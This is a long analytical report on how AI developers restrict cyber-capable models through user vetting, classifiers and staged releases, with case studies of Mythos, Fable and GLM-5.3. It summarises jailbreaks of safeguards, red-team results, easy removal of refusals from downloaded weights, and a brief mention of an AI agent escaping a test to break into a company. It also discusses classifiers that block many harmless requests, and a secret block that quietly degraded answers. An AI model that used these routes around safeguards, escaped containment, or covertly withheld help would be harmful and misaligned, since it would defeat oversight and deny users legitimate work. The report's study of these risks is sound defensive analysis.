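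Making the check stricter can keep out more malicious applicants, but it can also turn away more honest ones. In a hypothetical case, 10,000 people apply and 100 of them are malicious. A check that stops 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 5% of the honest ones lets in 10 malicious applicants and turns away 495 honest ones. About 85% of the people it rejects are honest (495 ÷ 585). Whether that is a good trade depends on how much damage those 10 people can do with the model, which is a reason to have stricter checks for stronger capabilities and lighter ones for the rest.

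There don't seem to be published figures for the real error rates, so outsiders can judge the design of these programmes but not their accuracy.

### What banks have learned

Banks have checked their customers for decades, under legal duties that AI companies mostly don't have. A bank identifies a new customer, asks what the account is for, watches the transactions and reports suspicious ones to the authorities.

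The results are discouraging if the aim is to stop criminals. In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seized or froze less than 1% of the criminal money passing through the financial system, and probably about 0.2%. The estimate is old and rough, and it leaves out deterrence. The checks presumably keep some criminals from ever opening an account, but nobody can count them.

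Compliance is also patchy. For *Global Shell Games* (2012), the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and emailed thousands of firms that set up companies for clients, asking for a company that would be hard to trace to its owner. Of the firms that replied, 48% didn't ask for proper identification and 22% asked for none. These were mostly not banks, but international standards still expected them to identify their customers.

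Companies that host AI models have one advantage over banks because they can read a user's request, while a bank sees that money moved and has to guess why. For example, a request to attack a named hospital is better evidence of intent than a transfer of $9,000.

In some ways, AI companies are worse placed than banks to catch misuse. A money launderer has to keep using the bank, so the bank has repeated chances to notice. Someone who needs one working exploit may get it in an afternoon, and cancelling their account doesn't take the exploit back. Banks also report their suspicions to a national authority that can combine reports from many institutions, while it isn't clear whether OpenAI would find out if Anthropic rejected an applicant.

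I expect AI companies' checks on users to work much like banks' checks on customers. They would help investigators and keep out careless criminals, but would be weak against organised groups that can recruit someone respectable to pass them.

 They may also scare off some people who would otherwise have tried.

### Documented failures

While Anthropic was limiting Mythos Preview to organisations it had selected, people outside that group gained access. Stricter questions for applicants wouldn't have stopped them, because they had never gone through Anthropic's selection. Each organisation with access is another place where it can leak, and Anthropic had admitted about 200 by June. Anthropic later set security conditions for approved organisations, such as short-lived credentials and restricted devices, which address this kind of failure more directly than an ID check does.

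OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process for Daybreak Blue, removed access from the affected individual accounts and asked their owners to apply again. Presumably some of them had gained access without meeting the intended standard. OpenAI called the problem "our error". Honest researchers who were affected lost a working tool until a second review.

Resale happens on a much larger scale, though the known cases involve ordinary accounts. In February, Anthropic linked 24,000 fraudulent accounts to Chinese developers, which shows how little an ordinary sign-up does to establish who a user is. In the same announcement, Anthropic described commercial services that resell access to Claude, including one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Requiring a government ID and a physical key for each account would make a network of that size far more expensive,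 but it would be less of an obstacle to someone who needs only one account.

Thieves also steal accounts from real customers. The security company Group-IB found saved ChatGPT logins from 101,134 infected devices in data that criminals were trading between June 2022 and May 2023. Most belonged to ordinary users, but a stolen login is more useful to a thief if its owner has passed a check, because the thief gains the owner's verified status. Anthropic pays outside firms to watch black markets for leaked credentials, and OpenAI's hardware keys are also meant to protect against account theft. OpenAI has probably done more to prevent this than any other failure of its checks on individual members.

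### Privacy

Applicants give up a good deal of privacy. They hand over an ID and perhaps a photograph of their face, then accept monitoring of work that is often confidential. A security researcher's requests may describe unfixed flaws, so the stored records would be valuable to a thief.

The companies answer that they can't detect misuse without seeing how their models are used. Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* shows that the company's programme at first excluded organisations whose data Anthropic didn't retain. The programme now admits those with a special exemption, for internal work. Anthropic is also preparing a system that lets eligible organisations keep the records in cloud storage they control. That is a reasonable compromise for a bank or a hospital group, but an independent researcher has no comparable option.

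### Who gets left out

Individuals can't normally reach the upper levels of access at either company, however skilled they are. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, concluded from early cases that Anthropic gave most weight to public work tied to a particular organisation. This is weak evidence, but it fits the formal rules Anthropic published later. A self-taught researcher who reports flaws under a pseudonym will struggle to qualify, even though software makers may want to hear from such people.

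Companies also restrict access by location. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and *OpenAI imposes passkey rule for high-risk ChatGPT users* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that OpenAI was restricting access for higher-risk jurisdictions. When Anthropic widened access to Mythos Preview in June, the Financial Times named 14 of the countries involved. The trade publication IDM lists them, and all except India are rich. Anthropic wouldn't confirm the list. Governments can also restrict access by nationality, as the US order on Anthropic's models did that month.

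OpenAI's main response has been a $1 billion commitment, made in September, to subsidised access, training and support for defenders with few resources, including water utilities, local governments and small banks. It is starting with the United States and intends to expand to partner countries. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security. Subsidies help people who can't pay, but not those who are ineligible because of their country or because they have no employer.

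The number of approved users is also small compared with the need. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools. Even if only 200,000 do, the 2,000 organisations and workspaces in OpenAI's programme equal 1% of that number. The share of systems covered could be much higher, because one workspace can protect software that millions of people use.

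### Delay for defenders

The reviews are often quick. AppSec Santa describes a researcher who was blocked by Anthropic's safeguards in the morning and approved by the company about three hours later. The safeguards also block some users who are doing fairly harmless work. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes being blocked after asking Claude Code about patterns in the settings of Git, a tool for tracking changes to code.

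The two-week review for Red Team Access matters more. If open-weight models trail by four to seven months, the review takes up roughly 7% to 12% of the time before a similar model is available to download.

The longest delay comes before applications open. Selected organisations got Mythos Preview in April, but other security teams couldn't apply for direct access to a Mythos model through the Cyber Verification Program until about October. By then the downloadable GLM-5.3 had nearly matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. Those teams had partial substitutes in the meantime, as Fable 5 was on sale from June with its security abilities restricted, and from August Anthropic's enterprise customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code. Still, many defenders had a much shorter head start than the organisations that got access in April.

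### The power to choose

Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). A security vendor with access may find flaws that its competitors can't, so Anthropic's choice of partners can affect which vendors win business. Anthropic and OpenAI also sell their own security products, which gives them a commercial interest in the outcome.

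OpenAI says it wants to avoid this role. In April it wrote that it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and it promised clear, objective criteria that software could increasingly apply. Some of its requirements are like this, and anyone can check whether their security key qualifies. But an applicant's value to the wider security community is a matter of judgement, and OpenAI doesn't tell individuals why it rejected them on identity grounds.

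Anthropic's published lists of evidence are more specific, and a rejected applicant can try again after seven days. But Anthropic also reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. An independent appeal would address much of the objection at both companies, but it would slow decisions and let more people see sensitive applications.

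Anthropic now reviews every application for Specialized Access, which covers the most dangerous work, in collaboration with the US government. The government contributes knowledge of real threats, but its involvement also means that a company hired to test the power grid in Brazil can't use the model fully until Anthropic and the US government have reviewed its application.

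## Can one model be offered to everyone with its dangerous abilities blocked?

Yes, blocking works to a useful degree if the model stays on the developer's servers, but not if people can download it. Anthropic has sold Claude Fable 5 to the public since June 2026 with most of its hacking and biology abilities blocked. Skilled testers got past some of the blocks, but on long hacking tasks they needed days and mostly got partial results. The blocks also stop a lot of harmless work.

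A small number of users, vetted through identity checks, can use the model without these blocks. How much of the model everyone else can use depends on how accurately the blocks separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

### One set of weights

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights but differ in the software around them, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Fable's classifiers detect cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, and the development of frontier AI models. Anthropic lifts some of the blocks on these subjects for Mythos 5. Its security partners got the model without the cyber blocks, and Anthropic planned to give biologists a version without the biology and chemistry blocks but with the cyber blocks still on.

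Anthropic therefore has to train only one model, and it can change what a customer may do without retraining anything. But the model on general sale still has the restricted ability. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model without safeguards turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks in 88.4% of attempts. Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest model on general sale before Fable, succeeded in 8.8%.

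### What happens to a risky request

Suppose someone using Fable on Claude's website asks for code that exploits a browser flaw. A probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activity. If the request looks suspicious, the probe passes the conversation to a second language model that Anthropic has trained to recognise harmful security work. The system then blocks or allows the request based on both results. Anthropic presumably uses two stages because running a second language model on every request would be slow and expensive.

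If the system blocks the request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead, though Opus has its own safeguards and may also refuse. The user sees a notice about the switch and a label showing which model replied. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. If the user has turned off automatic switching, a block pauses the conversation.

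When Fable declines a request made through the API, the developer gets a message saying so and saying which classifier was responsible, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Another model answers the request only if the developer has set that up.

With the fallback, an attacker who triggers the classifiers gets about as much help as Opus 4.8 would have given. Anthropic concludes that Fable gives attackers nothing beyond what Opus 4.8 offers, which is true only while the classifiers work.

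One of the four blocks was originally secret. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable limited its help with frontier AI development without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that the block affected 0.03% of traffic. After criticism, Anthropic apologised and made the block visible, like the others. A secret block gives attackers less feedback, but honest users can't tell that they are getting a worse answer than the model could give.

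Anthropic also keeps Fable and Mythos traffic for 30 days, because some attacks are visible only across many requests. It says it doesn't train models on this data, logs every time a person looks at it, and almost always deletes it after 30 days. Since September, however, eligible business customers have been able to use Fable with no retention, and so temporarily without this protection, while Anthropic finishes a system that stores the records in the customers' own cloud.

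### How well the blocks hold

Nearly all the published evidence comes from Anthropic or from testers working with it, and the system card has the details.

| Tester | What they attacked | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public bug bounty, about 100,000 attempts | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | No universal jailbreak, two that worked on single tasks |
| Private bug bounty, 2,000 submissions | Fable 5 | No successful jailbreak |
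| Anthropic's automated attacker, up to 400 turns a task | Fable 5 | Completed 5% of short tasks, against 57% on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a few hours and then about two days | Fable 5's launch safeguards | Answers to single questions, then some steps of longer attacks |
| Trajectory Labs, a security testing company | Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards | One working Firefox exploit, no universal jailbreak |

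When it launched Fable, Anthropic said that a bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. The system card shows that the hours are an estimate and that testers spent most of them attacking Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 had the same classifier as Fable and a probe trained on the same data, so the result is relevant to Fable, but it is less direct evidence than the announcement suggested.

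The participants also worked under limits that a real attacker might not face. They had no API access, so they couldn't automate their attempts on a large scale, and they couldn't rewind a conversation after a block. Anthropic's automated attacker could rewind, which makes its 5% result more informative. Some of those tasks were simple and arguably harmless.

AISI's result is the least reassuring. Within a few hours, its testers found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it through several steps of an attack, but they couldn't reliably complete a long one. They were still working on it when Fable launched. AISI cautioned against using these times to compare Fable with other models, because it had to adapt its methods to long tasks.

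Anthropic claims little more than this. It expects the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and hopes that jailbreaks will take enough time and resources for it to notice them before anyone uses them widely.

Classifiers have many chances to catch a long attack. On ExploitBench, the test of writing attacks for Chrome flaws, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. If a classifier had an independent 50% chance of missing each harmful step, it would miss ten in a row only about once in a thousand attempts (0.5^10). But the misses aren't independent, because a good jailbreak fools the classifier in the same way at every step. AISI's progress from single answers to several steps matters for this reason.

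After launch, Anthropic opened a programme for outsiders to report cyber jailbreaks of Fable. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* calls the programme unusually transparent because researchers don't have to sign a secrecy agreement and may tell other affected companies. But the programme pays nothing and doesn't cover biology. Most other developers exclude jailbreaks from such programmes.

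### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that it believes are probably harmless, and calls these the safety margin. It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. With a larger margin, an attacker who slightly fools the classifier tends to get help with one of these requests, such as finding a simple flaw, rather than a working attack.

In July, Anthropic described how it wanted Fable's classifiers to treat four kinds of security work:

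| Kind of request | Examples | Intended treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited | Ransomware, hiding from antivirus software, sabotaging a water system | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Block until access controls improve |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can also find | Allow many, but block a large share as a margin |
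| Benign | Writing secure code, installing patches, reading logs | Allow, with some accidental blocks |

Even a good classifier will mostly block honest people, because misuse is rare. Suppose that 100 out of a million requests are harmful. All the numbers in this example are invented:

| Setting | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocked requests that are harmful |
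| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow margin | 90 of 100 | About 5,000 (0.5%) | 1.8% |
| Wide margin | 99 of 100 | About 30,000 (3%) | 0.3% |

With the wide margin, the classifier blocks nine more harmful requests and about 25,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 2,800 harmless requests for each additional harmful one. That could be worthwhile if one of the nine would have helped someone shut down a hospital, but clearly not if all nine came from students copying a textbook exercise. For half of the blocked requests to be harmful, the classifier could block only about one in every 10,000 harmless requests.

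Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct blocks and counts sessions rather than requests, so it isn't a false-positive rate. It also averages together people who never mention security or biology and people who work only on those subjects. IBM's Valentina Palmiotti complained at launch that Fable rejected "any request that could be tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post, SC Media reported. This can happen because the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results.

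The blocks also make the model somewhat worse at ordinary work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. The two are the same model, so Fable's safeguards probably account for most of the five-point gap.

In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi defends the trade, arguing that without the safeguards the public wouldn't have got Mythos and would have been using Opus all the time instead of 5% of the time. That is a good answer for most users, but it doesn't help a security researcher much if they pay Fable's price and keep getting Opus.

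### Scoring a jailbreak

Jailbreaks vary widely in severity, and developers and governments have had no agreed way to compare them. In June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model over a reported jailbreak whose seriousness Anthropic disputed. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended access for everyone. In July, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreak severity, which it is developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

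| Criterion | Scores low if | Scores high if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works on one flaw | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

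The scores add up to a severity level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise the level if the formula seems to understate the danger, but they may not lower it. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain gets level 0 without further scoring, however broad, easy or well known it is.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw would have been serious before any other tool could find it, but would score zero today because every security scanner detects it.

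A rival's release can have the same effect. In July, the best downloadable models were far behind Fable 5 at writing attacks on Chrome. By the end of August, people could download GLM-5.3, which had closed about half of the gap on ExploitBench. A jailbreak that gets Fable 5 to write these attacks would then give an attacker less than before, so it should score lower on capability gain, even though neither the jailbreak nor Fable 5 had changed.

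Anthropic applied this reasoning to the June report. It found that several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws that the jailbroken Fable had identified, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration attack.

This comparison with other models is a sensible way to decide how urgently to fix a jailbreak, but a poor way to judge how dangerous a model is overall. If every developer uses it, all their models can become more dangerous while each one's jailbreaks still score low. The score should also fall more when a downloadable model gives the same help than when a hosted model such as GPT-5.5 does. OpenAI can notice and ban attackers who use GPT-5.5 on its servers, but the developer of a downloadable model can't do this once attackers run it themselves.

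*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes that the US government use a different set of four criteria. Like Anthropic's scale, it rates a jailbreak as less severe if the capabilities it unlocks are already available. But it adds "depth", meaning whether a jailbreak works for a single answer, a conversation or a long task done by an agent. That would capture the difference between AISI's early and later results on Fable better than Anthropic's scale does.

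### Looser blocks since July

The safeguards first became stricter. Anthropic trained a new classifier before Fable returned on 1 July, and it blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding, so the 5% figure from launch may have been too low for that summer.

Anthropic next narrowed its block on biology questions. Fable had launched with almost all of them blocked, which Anthropic says let it release the model weeks or months earlier than if it had waited for a precise classifier. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from outside experts and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports about 85% fewer biology fallbacks to Opus in the company's own tests. People asking about symptoms or lab results noticed the change most. Questions about virology, toxicology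 and the design of new molecules still go to Opus.

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic said the cyber safeguards would interrupt users of Claude Code, its coding tool, about 60% less per session. Part of that drop comes from Anthropic's decision to let Fable look for software flaws. Writing exploits and running break-in tests still trigger the fallback. The change came weeks after GLM-5.3 had matched Fable 5 at finding flaws. Anthropic's July rules place an ability that others already offer in a less restricted category, though Anthropic didn't cite GLM-5.3 as a reason for the change.

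*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported in November that Fable 5.2 had blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as strong as the previous model's. The arrangement is otherwise the same. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) again describes one underlying model, with Mythos available by application.

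It is harder to tell whether the safeguards stayed as strong. In June, Anthropic reported finding no universal jailbreak, while for Fable 5.1 it reported no evidence of a "critical severity" one. The second statement is weaker, because a broad jailbreak could be rated below critical if it gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere.

The fallback model may become a problem too. In November, Anthropic was still sending blocked cyber requests to Opus 4.8, even though it had released Opus 5 and 5.5. It has good reason to keep the old model, because Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 67.6% on the hacking test CyScenarioBench, above the 61.7% of the restricted Mythos 5.1. But as Fable improves and the fallback doesn't, honest users lose more each time a request is blocked by mistake.

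### OpenAI's approach and free users

OpenAI also gives the public a strong model with safeguards and loosens them for vetted users. For the riskiest work, it has trained separate versions, such as GPT-5.4-Cyber, to refuse less. Anthropic's approach is more flexible because it can lift the biology blocks for one customer and the cyber blocks for another on the same model.

There is too little evidence to say whose safeguards are stronger. CNAS notes that in April, AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. Fable's result seems much better, but AISI warned against this kind of comparison, and OpenAI has since released several newer models. In OpenAI's own August test, the standard GPT-5.6 Sol completed very few advanced hacking requests, but the test didn't measure how well Sol resists a determined jailbreaker.

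Anthropic's safeguards depend mainly on the model and very little on the subscription. Everyone who uses Fable through Claude's apps gets the same classifiers and the same fallback, whether they pay $20 or $200 a month. Free users can't use Fable, so they get a weaker model with lighter safeguards. But weaker models are catching up, and Anthropic has already given Opus 5 its own switching system.

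OpenAI relies more on its free-tier safeguards because it offers everyone unlimited chat with Luna, a model it rates "High" for cyber and biological risk. Neither company seems to have published a test comparing what free and paid users can get the same model to do. Even if the safeguards are the same, paying users could do more harm with a jailbreak because they have stronger models and higher usage limits.

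### Why the design fails on downloads

Fable's probe and classifier are separate from its weights, and they work because every request passes through Anthropic's servers. Someone who downloads a model runs it on their own computer. The developer can publish a classifier alongside the weights, but the user can leave it out, which takes no skill.

A company that hosts an open-weight model for others can add classifiers. These protect against careless users, but a determined user can switch to another host or run the model on a rented computer.

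Refusals trained into the weights remain when someone downloads the model, but they are cheap to remove, as the Llama 2 case showed. The remaining option is to make the model worse at the dangerous task before publishing it, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Defenders then lose the ability too, and someone with the weights may be able to train it back in.

Training another model on Fable's answers, known as distillation, could also put Fable's abilities into a downloadable model, so distillation is one of the four blocked subjects. The new model would have some of Fable's skill but none of its classifiers. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic closed one known method by preventing new API accounts from keeping the record of Claude's reasoning when they edit its side of a conversation.

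Theft of Fable's weights would be worse, because the thief would have all of Mythos's abilities. In the June system card, Anthropic wrote that a highly sophisticated state attacker making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting the model's biology abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. Anthropic didn't think such attackers were prioritizing this.

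## What happened when Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos?

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and 143 days later anyone could download a model nearly as good at writing attacks. Large software companies seem to have used the head start well. Open-source projects, many of them run by volunteers, couldn't keep up with the flaws Anthropic reported to them. By November they had fixed about one in eight, as far as Anthropic knew.

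| Day | Date (2026) | Event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 7 April | Anthropic gives Mythos Preview to about 50 partners |
| 16 | 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 |
| 56 | 2 June | Anthropic announces access for about 150 more organisations |
| 63 | 9 June | Anthropic opens Fable 5 to the public and gives Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 66 | 12 June | A US export-control order leads Anthropic to switch off both models |
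| 85 | 1 July | Fable 5 returns |
| 93 | 9 July | OpenAI opens GPT-5.6 Sol to the public |
| 129 | 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 but holds back its weights |
| 143 | 28 August | Z.ai publishes the weights |

### The first nine weeks

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, but Anthropic withheld all of it from the public because of its skill at turning software flaws into working attacks. In an earlier test, Claude Opus 4.6 had tried several hundred times to do this with known flaws in Firefox and succeeded twice. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, according to figures quoted in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic expected other developers to reach this level soon, and some of them might not be careful about who used their models.

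Anthropic therefore set up Project Glasswing, which gave the model to organisations whose software many people depend on. The partners included Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic offered $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on day 16, and some critics argued that it was about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. If they were right, the restriction kept very little from attackers after the first two weeks. The comparison was complicated, partly because some of the tests had used an early version of Mythos Preview. In May, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5-Cyber matched Mythos in outside tests of finding flaws and writing attacks, but OpenAI restricted that model too.

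The expansion on 2 June covered industries that the first group had mostly missed, such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most partners' code could affect more than 100 million people. The organisations added in June had at most 87 days before GLM-5.3 became downloadable, and less in practice, because each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model. They had a shorter head start than the first group, even though utilities tend to update their systems slowly.

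Anthropic wrote in the same announcement that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later it released Fable 5, saying that safeguards made the model safe for general use. Anthropic had doubled the number of staff working on the safeguards in the month before launch, and outside testers had been attacking them for weeks, so the work must have been nearly finished when Anthropic described it as still to be done.

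### The order that switched off Fable and Mythos

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a government order to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered people abroad, foreign citizens in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. It was probably framed around nationality because US export rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign citizen inside the country as an export. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls on AI.

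The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic couldn't establish users' citizenship from an email address and a credit card, so it switched the models off for everyone, including Americans.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. With their method, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix what was wrong with it. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

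Anthropic complied but argued that every developer's safeguards have narrow jailbreaks, so recalling models over them would stop nearly all new releases. It also objected to the procedure, because the letter gave no details of the security concern and the government had provided only verbal evidence. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe models, but under a law with clear and transparent rules.

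There doesn't seem to be a published account of the government's reasoning, so most of what is known about it comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing down the jailbreak. The government's alarm was understandable, because Anthropic had spent two months explaining that this level of hacking ability was too dangerous for the public, and then someone reportedly got past the safeguards within days of launch. Officials couldn't have known straight away how narrow the jailbreak was. Anthropic and the government then spent about two weeks reviewing the evidence.

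The order was still a poor fit for the problem. It left Americans free to use the model, though an American criminal can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal can. It also covered Mythos 5, whose users had already passed Anthropic's vetting and had most of the cyber blocks lifted, so they gained little from a way around Fable's blocks. But it didn't cover Mythos Preview, which is only modestly worse at hacking than Mythos 5.

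On 26 June, the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a stricter classifier. Anthropic says US government testers agreed the old and new safeguards were both "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It isn't clear whether the government asked for any of this in exchange for lifting the controls.

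The public lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days, and selected partners lost access to Mythos 5 for at least 14 days. The order did not slow down OpenAI or Z.ai.

### Z.ai's two weeks

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, saying that the model's hacking ability had grown faster than expected and that it would hold back the weights for two weeks. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, who believed this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying an open release. The delay itself was less unusual, since Moonshot had planned a slightly shorter one for Kimi K3.

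Z.ai did several things in those weeks:

- It let selected security partners test the model in controlled settings.
- It worked on safeguards, which included screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to refuse malicious tasks.
- It planned to limit the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users, through a trusted access programme.
- It started a scheme to check open-source projects for flaws, and a public ledger of the flaws its models had found.

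An open-weight developer can't withdraw a model once it has released the weights, so it has good reason to test first, but it also has commercial reasons to hurry. Z.ai's plan was a compromise that delayed only the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that customers could already use the hosted model for as little as $18 a month. Z.ai could at least monitor those customers. Before the two weeks were up, Z.ai also published the weights of a smaller relative, GLM-5.3 Flash, under a permissive licence.

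A two-week delay leaves very little time for repairs. Anthropic found that a serious flaw took about two weeks to patch on average after someone had confirmed and reported it. Z.ai's ledger covered 2,436 flaws in 269 projects when GLM-5.3 was announced. Only 53 of them were public, and the other 2,383 were under embargo, according to news.baeke.info (2026). The delay was more useful for finding out what the model could do than for protecting anyone from it. Z.ai could have cancelled the release if the partners had found something alarming, though it isn't clear what would have been alarming enough.

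The safeguards mattered much less once the weights were released. Axios reported that Z.ai acknowledged it wouldn't be able to control how people changed or used the model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic later tried simple ways of getting past GLM-5.3's refusals in simulated tests, and they worked between 64% and 100% of the time.

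Two obstacles remained. GLM-5.3's licence is more restrictive than GLM-5.2's, and running the model takes at least 217 gigabytes of memory, according to the German site KIberblick. That figure must be for a heavily compressed copy. A criminal group could still rent a server with that much memory.

Z.ai argued that defenders need open models, and it had a good example from July, when the AI company Hugging Face was investigating a break-in by an OpenAI agent that had escaped from a test. Safeguards prevented leading American models from helping, so Hugging Face used Z.ai's open model, GLM-5.2.

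### What defenders found

The partners' results are impressive but hard to check. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May (day 45) they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and that most partners had found hundreds each. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. A release from the security company Palo Alto Networks included over five times as many patches as usual.

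Anthropic didn't report how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed. Companies can repair their own code without telling anyone, so much of Glasswing's benefit, and any failures, may be invisible.

There is much better data on open-source software, because Anthropic keeps a public count of the flaws its models find in it. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, reproduces the early disclosure and patch figures, and Anthropic (2026) gives the latest ones.

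| Open-source flaws | 22 May (day 45) | 2 November (day 209) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |

By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the possible flaws and confirmed 6,009, or 94%. The confirmed flaws include some that someone had already reported and some that maintainers are unlikely to fix because attackers can't easily reach them. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure.

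Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, audited the project's records as it approached its fifth month. GLM-5.3's weights came out around the same time, so the audit gives a rough idea of how far the open-source work had got when the head start ended. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patches, out of 26,153 possible flaws. But *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) points out that the more detailed ledger listed only 202 patches, and had more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones.

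Garrity also found that Claude overrates severity. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings. This affects the headline figures less than it might seem, because when outside firms and Anthropic checked 1,752 open-source flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical, they agreed with the severity rating for 62%.

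Not all of these repairs can be credited to the restriction. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, the same companies could have used it to find the same flaws. The restriction helped to the extent that they fixed flaws before attackers had an equally good tool. It was also imperfect, because some people outside the chosen organisations got access. But a head start can be useful even if companies don't fix every flaw. A single patch to a widely used program can protect millions of people, so even 421 patches could do a lot of good if they fixed the right flaws.

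### Why patching became the bottleneck

Several people have to act on an open-source flaw before anyone is safer. First, a model flags a possible flaw. Someone at an outside firm then reproduces it, judges how serious it is, checks whether a fix already exists and writes a report. A maintainer reads the report, writes a patch that doesn't break anything else, and releases it. Finally, each user has to install the new version.

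Mythos Preview made finding possible flaws far faster, but the later steps only somewhat faster. Between 22 May and 2 November, Anthropic's count of possible flaws rose by about 91 a day, reports to maintainers by 21 a day and known patches by 3.2 a day. At that patching rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the flaws already reported to them, even if no more arrived (4,458 ÷ 3.2 = about 1,390 days). This is an extrapolation rather than a forecast, and Anthropic probably misses some patches that developers release without announcing them.

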